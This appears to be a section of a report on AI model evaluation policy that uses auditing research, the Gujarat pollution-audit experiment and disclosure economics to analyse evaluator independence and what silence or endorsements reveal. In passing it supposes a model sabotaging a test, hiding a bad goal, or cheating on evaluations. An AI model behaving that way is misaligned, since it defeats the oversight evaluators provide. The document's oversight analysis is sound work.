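Researchers can see which companies later failed, whether or not they received a going-concern warning, and so check auditors' judgments against what happened. Nobody can yet do this for AI evaluators. Researchers have also studied whether clients punish auditors for warning, and one team ran a field experiment that changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

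### Missed failures and false alarms

An auditor can seem to have erred when a company fails without a warning, or when a company survives after receiving one. In the American studies reviewed in *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013), roughly 40% to 50% of bankrupt companies had received no warning in their last audit report. Roughly 80% to 90% of the companies that did receive a warning survived the following year.

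Auditors therefore look both too timid and too alarmist, as one would expect when failure is rare and hard to foresee. Suppose 100 of 1,000 struggling companies will go bankrupt within a year, and auditors warn about 300 of the 1,000, including 60 that will fail. They miss 40% of the failures, and 80% of the companies they warn about survive. If they warned about only 150 companies, including 40 that will fail, 73% of those companies would survive, but the auditors would miss 60% of the failures.

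In *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021) reviewed another 172 studies and cautioned that neither outcome is really an auditor's error. Auditing standards have never required auditors to predict what will happen. An auditor who warns ten companies that each have a 30% chance of failing should expect seven to survive. Some companies may also survive because the warning pushed their managers to raise money.

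Auditors may issue more warnings without having become braver. Carson, Fargher and Zhang (2016), in *Trends in Auditor Reporting in Australia*, found that Australian auditors drew attention to going-concern problems more often between 2005 and 2013, and attributed this to prolonged economic uncertainty.

### Large British failures

The British record looks worse. *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, examined the last audit reports on the 250 largest publicly traded British companies that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only about a quarter of the reports contained a warning, and some of the companies that received none had visible problems.

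| Last accounts before liquidation | Companies | Companies with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 250 | About 25% |
| Debts exceeded assets | 66 | 26 (39%) |
| Debts exceeded assets and the company made a loss | 39 | 20 (51%) |

The most troubling part of the study is the 19 companies in the last row that received no warning, even though auditors could see that they were losing money and owed more than they owned. Some may have had a parent company or a lender willing to support them, but all 19 failed soon afterwards.

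Among the four biggest audit firms, EY warned least often, at 20%, and KPMG most often, at 38%. Smaller firms warned 17% of the time. Brackley and colleagues caution against ranking the firms, because KPMG and Deloitte had audited weaker companies, which are easier to identify as risky.

The study counts only missed failures. An auditor that warned about every client would have scored 100%, so the study cannot show how many more warnings would have been worthwhile. The American samples include many smaller companies and count bankruptcy filings instead of liquidations, so the gap between the two countries may partly reflect the samples rather than the auditors. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, objected that the research overlooked company directors' part in the failures and the government's decision to drop its planned reforms, but neither objection explains why auditors did not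 warn about companies with such weak accounts.

### Dismissal and opinion shopping

A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can look for another auditor who will give a better one. Chow and Rice tested for this practice, known as opinion shopping, in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (1982). They compared American companies that had received a qualified opinion with those that had not, and allowed for other common reasons for changing auditors, such as new managers or a merger. Companies with a qualified opinion were more likely to switch, but switching did not seem to get them a better opinion the next year.

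The association in this comparison may not be causal, because companies with qualified opinions are often in financial trouble and might have changed auditors anyway to save money. The second finding is also less reassuring than it looks, because it doesn't show what the old auditor would have written if the company had stayed.

In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), Lennox used data on listed British companies to build a statistical model of audit opinions. He predicted each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched, then checked whether companies tended to choose the option with the lower predicted chance.

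Suppose company A has a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion if it stays with its auditor and 45% if it switches, while company B has a 30% chance if it stays and 50% if it switches. Each chooses the auditor more likely to give it a favourable opinion, so A switches and B stays. A researcher who compares only the results will see a 45% chance of an unfavourable opinion for the company that switched and 30% for the one that stayed, and will wrongly conclude that switching doesn't help.

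Lennox estimated that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to replace their auditor, and concluded that opinion shopping works. His evidence is weaker than an experiment because it depends on how well his model predicts opinions that no auditor wrote. Still, it suggests that the threat of dismissal matters even when nobody is dismissed, since a company has no reason to replace a lenient auditor.

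Chen, Peng and colleagues applied his method to Chinese companies in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (2016) and found evidence that these companies also shop among the partners of a single audit firm. A rule that requires companies to disclose a change of audit firm would not reveal this.

Auditors are especially at risk of dismissal when their warnings seem unnecessary in hindsight. Geiger and colleagues cite a 1998 study that found that companies that survive after a warning are significantly more likely to change auditors. Most warned companies survive, so an auditor who warns usually has a client who believes the warning was wrong.

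### Fees, lawsuits and reputation

If auditors fear losing clients, they should be most reluctant to warn the clients who pay the most. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam tested this in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), soon after American companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors. They studied only financially distressed companies, because a healthy company would not receive a warning whatever it paid. After adjusting for the companies' financial condition and for the possibility that fees and opinions affect each other, they found no significant link between warnings and either audit fees or fees for other services, such as consulting.

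They suggested that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the benefit of pleasing a client. This is plausible, but the absence of a link between fees and warnings doesn't prove it. A high audit fee may mean that the auditor did more work and so found more problems, which could hide some reluctance to report them.

Later results are mixed. Blay and Geiger's *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence* (2013) found that auditors were less likely to have warned about clients that later paid them higher fees. Auditors may have been protecting future income, but a company in serious financial trouble also tends to shrink and buy fewer services, and the study could only partly adjust for that.

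The evidence on lawsuits is a little stronger, because changes in the law alter the risk for all auditors at once. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue over misleading accounts. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) reported that auditors were then less likely to have warned about companies that went bankrupt. *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) found that auditors warned about a larger share of the companies that went bankrupt after Enron's collapse in late 2001 destroyed the reputation of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Economic conditions also changed in both periods, so lawsuits and reputation may not explain the whole shift, but both results suggest that auditors warn more often when they face a greater risk from staying silent.

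The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation encourages auditors to warn only if the penalty for staying silent is large. Brackley and colleagues calculated that the British regulator's fines for poor audits between 2015 and 2022 averaged 0.16% of the four biggest firms' revenue. Those firms earned 75% to 85% of their revenue from work other than audits, which gives them another reason to stay on good terms with clients.

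### Whether warnings hasten failure

Auditors and their clients often worry that a warning could cause the failure it describes, for example by frightening lenders. An auditor who believes this may keep quiet to protect the client's employees as well as the audit fees.

Companies that receive warnings fail more often, but auditors warn about the weakest ones, so the higher failure rate alone doesn't show what effect the warnings have. Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues estimated in *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (2016) that a warning raises the chance of bankruptcy by less than one percentage point on average. Their model allows a warning both to reflect what the auditor privately knows and to make bankruptcy more likely. If they are right, the fear that warnings cause bankruptcy is mostly exaggerated, although the effect could be much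 larger for a company that depends on one nervous bank.

Nearly all this research relies on records of what companies and auditors chose to do. Of the 172 studies that Geiger and colleagues reviewed, 153 used archival records and 12 were experiments. None of the studies of real audits described above randomly assigned auditors to companies.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers assigned auditors at random, though these auditors measured pollution instead of checking accounts.

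Since 1996 the most polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions on three visits and sent the results to the regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the required measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking them.

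The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
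- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without having told the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

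Reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that 93% of readings for dust and soot from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found that 59% of readings exceeded the limit. Auditors who invented readings apparently preferred values that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

The next table compares auditors' reports with the back-checks for all pollutants. The figures for the new system combine the researchers' estimates for the old system with their estimates of the change. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.

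| Difference between audit reports and back-checks | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings reported as within the limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Extra readings reported as just below the limit | 27.0 percentage points | 8.5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. They reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly, so more honest firms joining the experiment can't explain the improvement.

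About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at comparison plants. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants strongly influenced the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

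The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and often remained above it. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

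The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second year, and nothing similar happened at the other plants, which suggests that the bonus may have had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, and something else might have changed at the same time. They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether auditors would eventually start colluding with the people who check them.

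Gujarat adopted part of the system. According to 3ie, which funds impact studies and supported the experiment, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. The scheme requires random assignment of auditors, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says that it also requires someone to double-check their work.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

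The most useful result for AI is that the same firm reported differently depending on whether the plant could choose it. This suggests that an evaluator's integrity, or a promise that payment won't depend on the results, is not enough protection when the developer decides whom to invite. Duflo and colleagues believe that this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. The effect is unlikely to be the same size in AI, because many auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented their readings, and nothing in the published record suggests that AI evaluators do anything like that. If AI evaluators bias their reports, they probably do so through scope, emphasis and omissions, which are much harder to measure.

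The experiment also suggests that pooled funding, which Anthropic wants in the long term, would not be enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that a central fund without random assignment would have let plants look for a friendly auditor. A developer could likewise look for a friendly evaluator among those funded by a foundation.

Random assignment would be difficult in AI because there are only a few dozen evaluators and they specialise. A body that assigned Apollo to test a model's knowledge of pathogens would get a poor report. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues note the same problem for financial auditors and suggest assigning them for more than a year at a time. A public body could perhaps draw up a short list of qualified evaluators for each subject and choose among them at random for two or three years. Making developers accept its choice would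 almost certainly require a law; in Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

Back-checks seem easier to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same saved version of the model, and the two could publish how far they agreed. This would work well for measurements, such as the share of hazardous biology requests that a model refuses, but less well for judgements on which two honest evaluators may disagree, such as whether a model could hide a bad goal. Even for measurements, the two would need to agree on the method first. The engineers and auditors in Gujarat used the same instruments and procedures, whereas METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

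The American findings on fees are the most reassuring, but they apply less well to AI evaluators. If lawsuits and reputation kept auditors honest with their best-paying clients, the findings are reassuring only where those pressures exist. Investors can sue an auditor who failed to warn them. It is much less clear who could sue an AI evaluator for staying silent about a dangerous model, but a developer could sue one for breaking its NDA. Unlike auditors, evaluators therefore face more legal risk from disclosing a problem than from staying silent.

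A big audit firm has so many clients that losing one rarely threatens it, and a reputation for honesty helps it keep the others. An AI evaluator has only a handful of possible clients, though its reputation also matters to donors and governments.

Finally, bankruptcies are public, dated and common enough to count, so people can calculate how often auditors missed them and embarrass the auditors who did. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind that developers' risk reports consider, so nobody can say how often evaluators would miss one. The lack of a catastrophe so far would be weak evidence for a developer who wanted to argue that evaluators are alarmist, because the company also survives after 80% to 90% of auditors' warnings, and a warning that leads a developer to fix its model will also look like a false alarm.

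Evaluators could build a partial record by making narrower forecasts that others can check. METR made one in November 2025, when it forecast an upper limit of 20 hours on the time horizon of OpenAI's models over the next six months. With a few dozen such forecasts, outsiders could work out how often an evaluator was too relaxed or too worried. A good score would show that the evaluator understands how fast models are improving, but not that it can tell when a model is hiding something.

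## What an evaluator's silence or endorsement tells the public

Readers who want an evaluator's opinion of a model often find nothing, or only a few approving lines. Two economics papers from 1981 explain when buyers should take a seller's silence as bad news. AI evaluation meets few of the conditions in those papers, so readers can usually conclude less from an evaluator's silence than they might expect.

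### When silence reveals bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may keep quiet, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". A label that promises at least six apples means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Buyers always assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to state the true number.

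In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold some of them. He noted that the result rests on a strong assumption, that buyers can check both the salesman's facts and a claim such as "I have reported everything I know." He left open the case in which buyers do not know how much data the salesman has.

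In AI evaluation, a developer with an approval right is in the seller's position. It wants the public to think well of its model, and it decides whether the report appears. If everyone knew that an evaluator had finished a report and that nothing prevented the developer from releasing it, an unpublished report would mean that the developer disliked it.

### Why the argument fails for evaluators

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price if published but would not harm the business. One explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none, so they do not assume the worst when a manager is silent.

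Grossman's apples show how large that benefit can be. Let every number from 0 to 100 be equally likely, and let half the sellers not know how many apples they have. Buyers will then value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples. Sellers who know that they have fewer than 41 keep quiet, and the rest speak up. The silent boxes come from the ignorant half, who have 50 apples on average, and from the 20.7% of all sellers who are hiding a low number and have 20.7 on average:

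(0.5 × 50 + 0.207 × 20.7) / 0.707 = 41.4

If only one seller in ten is ignorant, buyers still value a box at about 24 apples when its seller stays silent, so even a little uncertainty protects the sellers with the fewest apples. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case in which a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality, stays silent about low quality, and lets buyers think the tests may have shown nothing.

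Outsiders can sometimes detect withholding later. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest watching for managers who respond to bad news from elsewhere by releasing information that shows things are not so bad. These managers probably had the information all along but kept quiet while outsiders assumed something better. Similarly, if a developer publishes a mediocre evaluation only after a leak has made people fear something worse, readers can infer that it had been withholding the report.

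Readers often do not know whether an evaluator tested a given AI model, partly because evaluators such as METR refuse to say which unreleased models they have access to. If an evaluator did test the model and found a fault, readers do not know whether its contract allowed it to publish the finding.

### The arithmetic of silence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that second doubt matters. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models have a serious problem. The evaluator raises concerns about 160 of those 200 (80%) and mistakenly raises concerns about 80 of the other 800 (10%). That makes 240 concerns, 160 of them justified, and 760 clean results, 40 of them wrong.

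If the evaluator publishes every concern, it stays silent only about the 760 models with clean results. Of these, 40 have a serious problem, so when the evaluator is silent about a model, the public can lower its estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 5.3%.

Now let the evaluator publish only a quarter of its concerns. It keeps quiet about another 180 models, 120 of which have the problem. Readers see silence about 940 models, of which 160 have the problem, and the chance falls only to 17.0%. In general, if p is the chance of a problem beforehand, d the detection rate, f the rate of false alarms and s the share of concerns that get published, the chance after silence is

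p(1 − sd) / [p(1 − sd) + (1 − p)(1 − sf)].

The formula assumes that a justified concern is as likely to reach the public as a mistaken one. That may be too optimistic, since a developer has little reason to block a criticism it can easily rebut. If the developer allowed publication of half of the false alarms but only a tenth of the justified concerns, silence would lower the chance of a serious problem only to 19.5%. Only 16 of the 56 published concerns would be justified, so a published warning would mean a 29% chance of a serious problem instead of 67%.

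However, evaluators who fear losing access are more likely to withhold mild criticisms than grave ones, so their silence is somewhat better evidence that a model has no catastrophic fault than that it has no moderate one.

### The arithmetic of endorsement

If evaluators publish an approving statement after 90% of clean results and never otherwise, they approve 684 models, 36 of which have the problem. An approving statement therefore also lowers the chance that a model has the problem to 5.3%.

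An honest evaluator might still issue an approving statement after finding a concern it could not publish. For example, it could truthfully write that a model is unable to automate AI research while its contract stopped it from mentioning that the model had sabotaged a test. If evaluators issue such statements in 30% of the 180 withheld cases, there are 54 more approvals, 36 of them for models that have the problem. An approving statement then lowers the chance that a model has the problem to 9.8%. If evaluators could publish none of their concerns and approved 30% of the models they had concerns about, the figure would be 11.1%.

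If evaluators usually approve clean results, their silence is much more worrying. With a quarter of concerns published, they would say nothing about 202 models, and 88 of those (43.6%) would have the problem, which is more than double the starting chance. The table shows the results for other shares, and its last two columns use the same assumptions about approval.

| Share of concerns published | Chance after silence, if evaluators publish only concerns | Chance after an approving statement | Chance after silence, if evaluators usually approve clean results |
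|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 13.6% | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 17.0% | 9.8% | 43.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 11.1% | 47.5% |

The second and fourth columns both describe an evaluator that publishes nothing, but the chances differ enormously. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluator normally does. Investors know this about auditors, because every listed company must publish an audit opinion and a missing one would cause alarm. AI evaluators have no such custom, and most published engagements come from a few organisations with different habits.

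The habit of treating a missing endorsement as a warning would also be easy to undermine, because developers would press evaluators for a bland approving sentence in every case. If evaluators gave way and also approved 90% of the models with withheld concerns, an approving statement would lower the chance that the evaluator had concerns only to 17.0%, the same as silence from an evaluator that publishes just its concerns.

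### How people read missing information

The theory assumes that the audience is suspicious enough of silence, but laboratory experiments suggest that people often are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which a sender could either truthfully disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. Readers of AI evaluations are in a similar position because they rarely learn what an unpublished report contained.

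*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* tested what happens when senders have two facts to disclose instead of one. Senders disclosed more bad news because they expected that revealing only one fact would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious. Similarly, if a report covers a model's skill at cyberattacks but not whether it deceives its users, many readers would probably not ask about deception.

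A developer can also mislead without hiding anything bad, by choosing what to show. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of selection with plain concealment. In the experiment, a sender saw a hidden number and a set of noisy signals about it. The receiver tried to guess the number, and the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. The sender could show at most one signal in some versions and at most three in others. The pool held only that many signals, or 10, or 50, and both players knew its size.

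When senders had no more signals than they could fit in a message, they often hid the unfavourable ones. With a larger pool they had little need to, since they could fill the message with their best signals. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not enough. Their mistakes about concealed and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common.

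A developer that quotes one passage from an evaluator's long report in a system card has the same opportunity to select a favorable result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious problem, and that a model with the problem passes each independent test half the time, while a sound model passes 90% of the time. If the evaluator runs only one test and the model passes, the chance of a problem falls to 12%. If the evaluator runs ten tests and the developer picks one pass to publish, the chance stays at almost exactly 20%, because nearly every model with a problem passes at least one. Publishing all ten results, nine of them passes, would lower it to below 1%. Participants in the experiment knew how many signals the sender could choose from, but readers of a system card usually don't know how many tests the evaluator ran, which probably makes their errors worse.

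Farina and colleagues also found a minority of senders they call "deception averse". When the hidden number was high, these senders showed their best signals, but when it was low they refused to show high signals that would have misled the receiver. This made the messages more informative than the theory predicts. The researchers' simulations suggest that, because of these senders, a rule forcing everyone to disclose a fixed amount of evidence could do harm as well as good. An evaluator with the same scruples would rather publish nothing than a misleading endorsement. Requiring it to publish a statement in words that the developer must approve would end its silence, which might be the only sign that something was wrong.

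### Signals that restore information

Of the practices evaluators have already adopted, redaction statements probably do the most to help readers infer what an evaluator found. In the example where evaluators publish a quarter of their concerns, 54 of the 738 approvals come after a concern that the evaluator could not publish. An honest evaluator can add "nothing important to our conclusions was removed" to the other 684 but not to those 54, provided the concern was in its draft. An approval with the statement then lowers the chance of a problem to 5.3%. An approval without it, from an evaluator that normally includes one, would raise the chance to 67%.

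The omission of a statement can inform the public only if the evaluator was free to leave it out and readers notice that it is missing. The statement in METR's Frontier Risk Report also would not have revealed a concern that METR wrongly considered minor.

A note on independence, the evaluator's statement that the developer's review did not change the conclusions, is weaker. If the developer's reviewers asked for the softer text in half of the 54 cases and the evaluator softened it before anyone asked in the other half, the note can't truthfully appear on the first 27 reports, but it can appear on the other 27. An approval with such a note then lowers the chance to 7.6%.

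If an evaluator lists what it did and did not test, readers can adjust the detection rate. If a test could catch only 30% of serious problems instead of 80%, silence from an evaluator free to publish everything would lower the chance of a serious problem only to 16.3%. A narrow test with full freedom to publish is about as reassuring as a thorough test whose evaluator can publish a quarter of its concerns. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it had focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. A reader who took METR's broad agreement with OpenAI as a judgment of Sol's honesty would be using the wrong detection rate. Given how participants in the two-fact experiment behaved, it is better to name the untested subjects than to trust readers to notice what is missing.

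Naming the evaluator removes doubt about whether a test took place. Suppose that outsiders test half of all models, and that evaluators usually approve clean results but can publish only a quarter of their concerns. If readers don't know which models were tested, silence raises the chance of a problem only slightly, from 20% to 24%. If the developer has named an evaluator and that evaluator publishes nothing, the chance is 43.6%. A developer that expects an unwelcome report therefore has a reason not to name its evaluators, although Google may have had different reasons for leaving its testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro anonymous. Naming an evaluator also tells the public little if that evaluator was never going to publish, as with the biology experts who score a model's answers for OpenAI.

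METR's confidentiality rules are meant to prevent people from drawing conclusions from its silence, so staff should not even confirm that they lack access to a model. Giving the same reply about every developer would keep launch dates secret, but it would also hide bad test results.

When an evaluator publishes regularly, readers can notice an interruption. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to cover whole companies at set intervals, independent of model releases, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. METR lets companies withdraw without an announcement, but readers could notice a withdrawal by comparing the participants listed in each edition, for example if the number fell from four to three.

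How strongly a missing name suggests a serious problem depends on how often companies leave for innocent reasons. Suppose the 1,000 models are 1,000 participating companies, and half of those that received a concern in their private report leave. If 10% of the others also leave, because they are busy or dislike the paperwork, a departure raises the chance of a serious problem to 43%. If 40% do, it raises the chance to only 23%. A company with an innocent reason could protect itself by giving that reason publicly, or by letting METR confirm that the company withdrew before receiving its report.

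### The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

The percentages above don't describe any real model, and a sceptic could fairly say that they make guesswork look precise. Nobody knows how many frontier models have serious undetected problems, how often Apollo or METR would find one, or how many concerns developers have kept from the public. The numbers would also change as developers and evaluators learned how readers interpret them.

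The objection is right about the exact figures, but readers must interpret silence somehow, and treating it as approval assumes that evaluators detect most problems and that almost no findings are blocked. Some conclusions also hold without precise numbers. Readers can disagree about the starting chance that a model is dangerous and still agree on the strength of the evidence, which depends only on how much more often an evaluator would stay silent about a sound model than about a dangerous one. In the example with a quarter of concerns published, evaluators stay silent about 97.5% of sound models and 80% of dangerous ones. That difference is small, so silence would lower a reader's estimate only from 50% to 45%, or from 2% to 1.6%. A reader who knows nothing about the contract can at least say that silence leaves the chance between 5.3% and 20%, as long as evaluators do not customarily publish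 approvals.

Better disclosure would narrow that range. The easiest estimate to improve is the share of concerns that reach the public. Developers could publish the publication terms of each contract in full, and evaluators could report each year how many evaluations they began, how many raised a concern, how many led to a publication, and how many publications the developer blocked or cut. An evaluator with several clients could combine its figures to avoid identifying any developer. With only two or three clients, a blocked report might still be easy to trace, so a small organisation might reasonably wait until it had several years of data before reporting.

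Measuring an evaluator's detection rate requires an experiment. A developer or a government institute could train a set of models, plant a hidden fault in some of them, and have the evaluator test them all without knowing which were faulty. The sound models would also show how often the evaluator raises false alarms. If it found 16 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of its detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If the evaluator published all its findings, its silence about a model would then leave a 2% to 11% chance that the model was faulty. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, so the true detection rate could well be lower.

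Evaluators could make their endorsements easier to interpret by announcing in advance when they will issue one, such as after every evaluation in which they found no concern and got the access they requested. Readers could then treat a missing endorsement as a sign that one of those conditions had failed. An evaluator can adopt this rule on its own for tests of public models. For unreleased models, it would need the developer's agreement, and under terms like OpenAI's supplier clauses, it might need permission even to publish the yearly counts.
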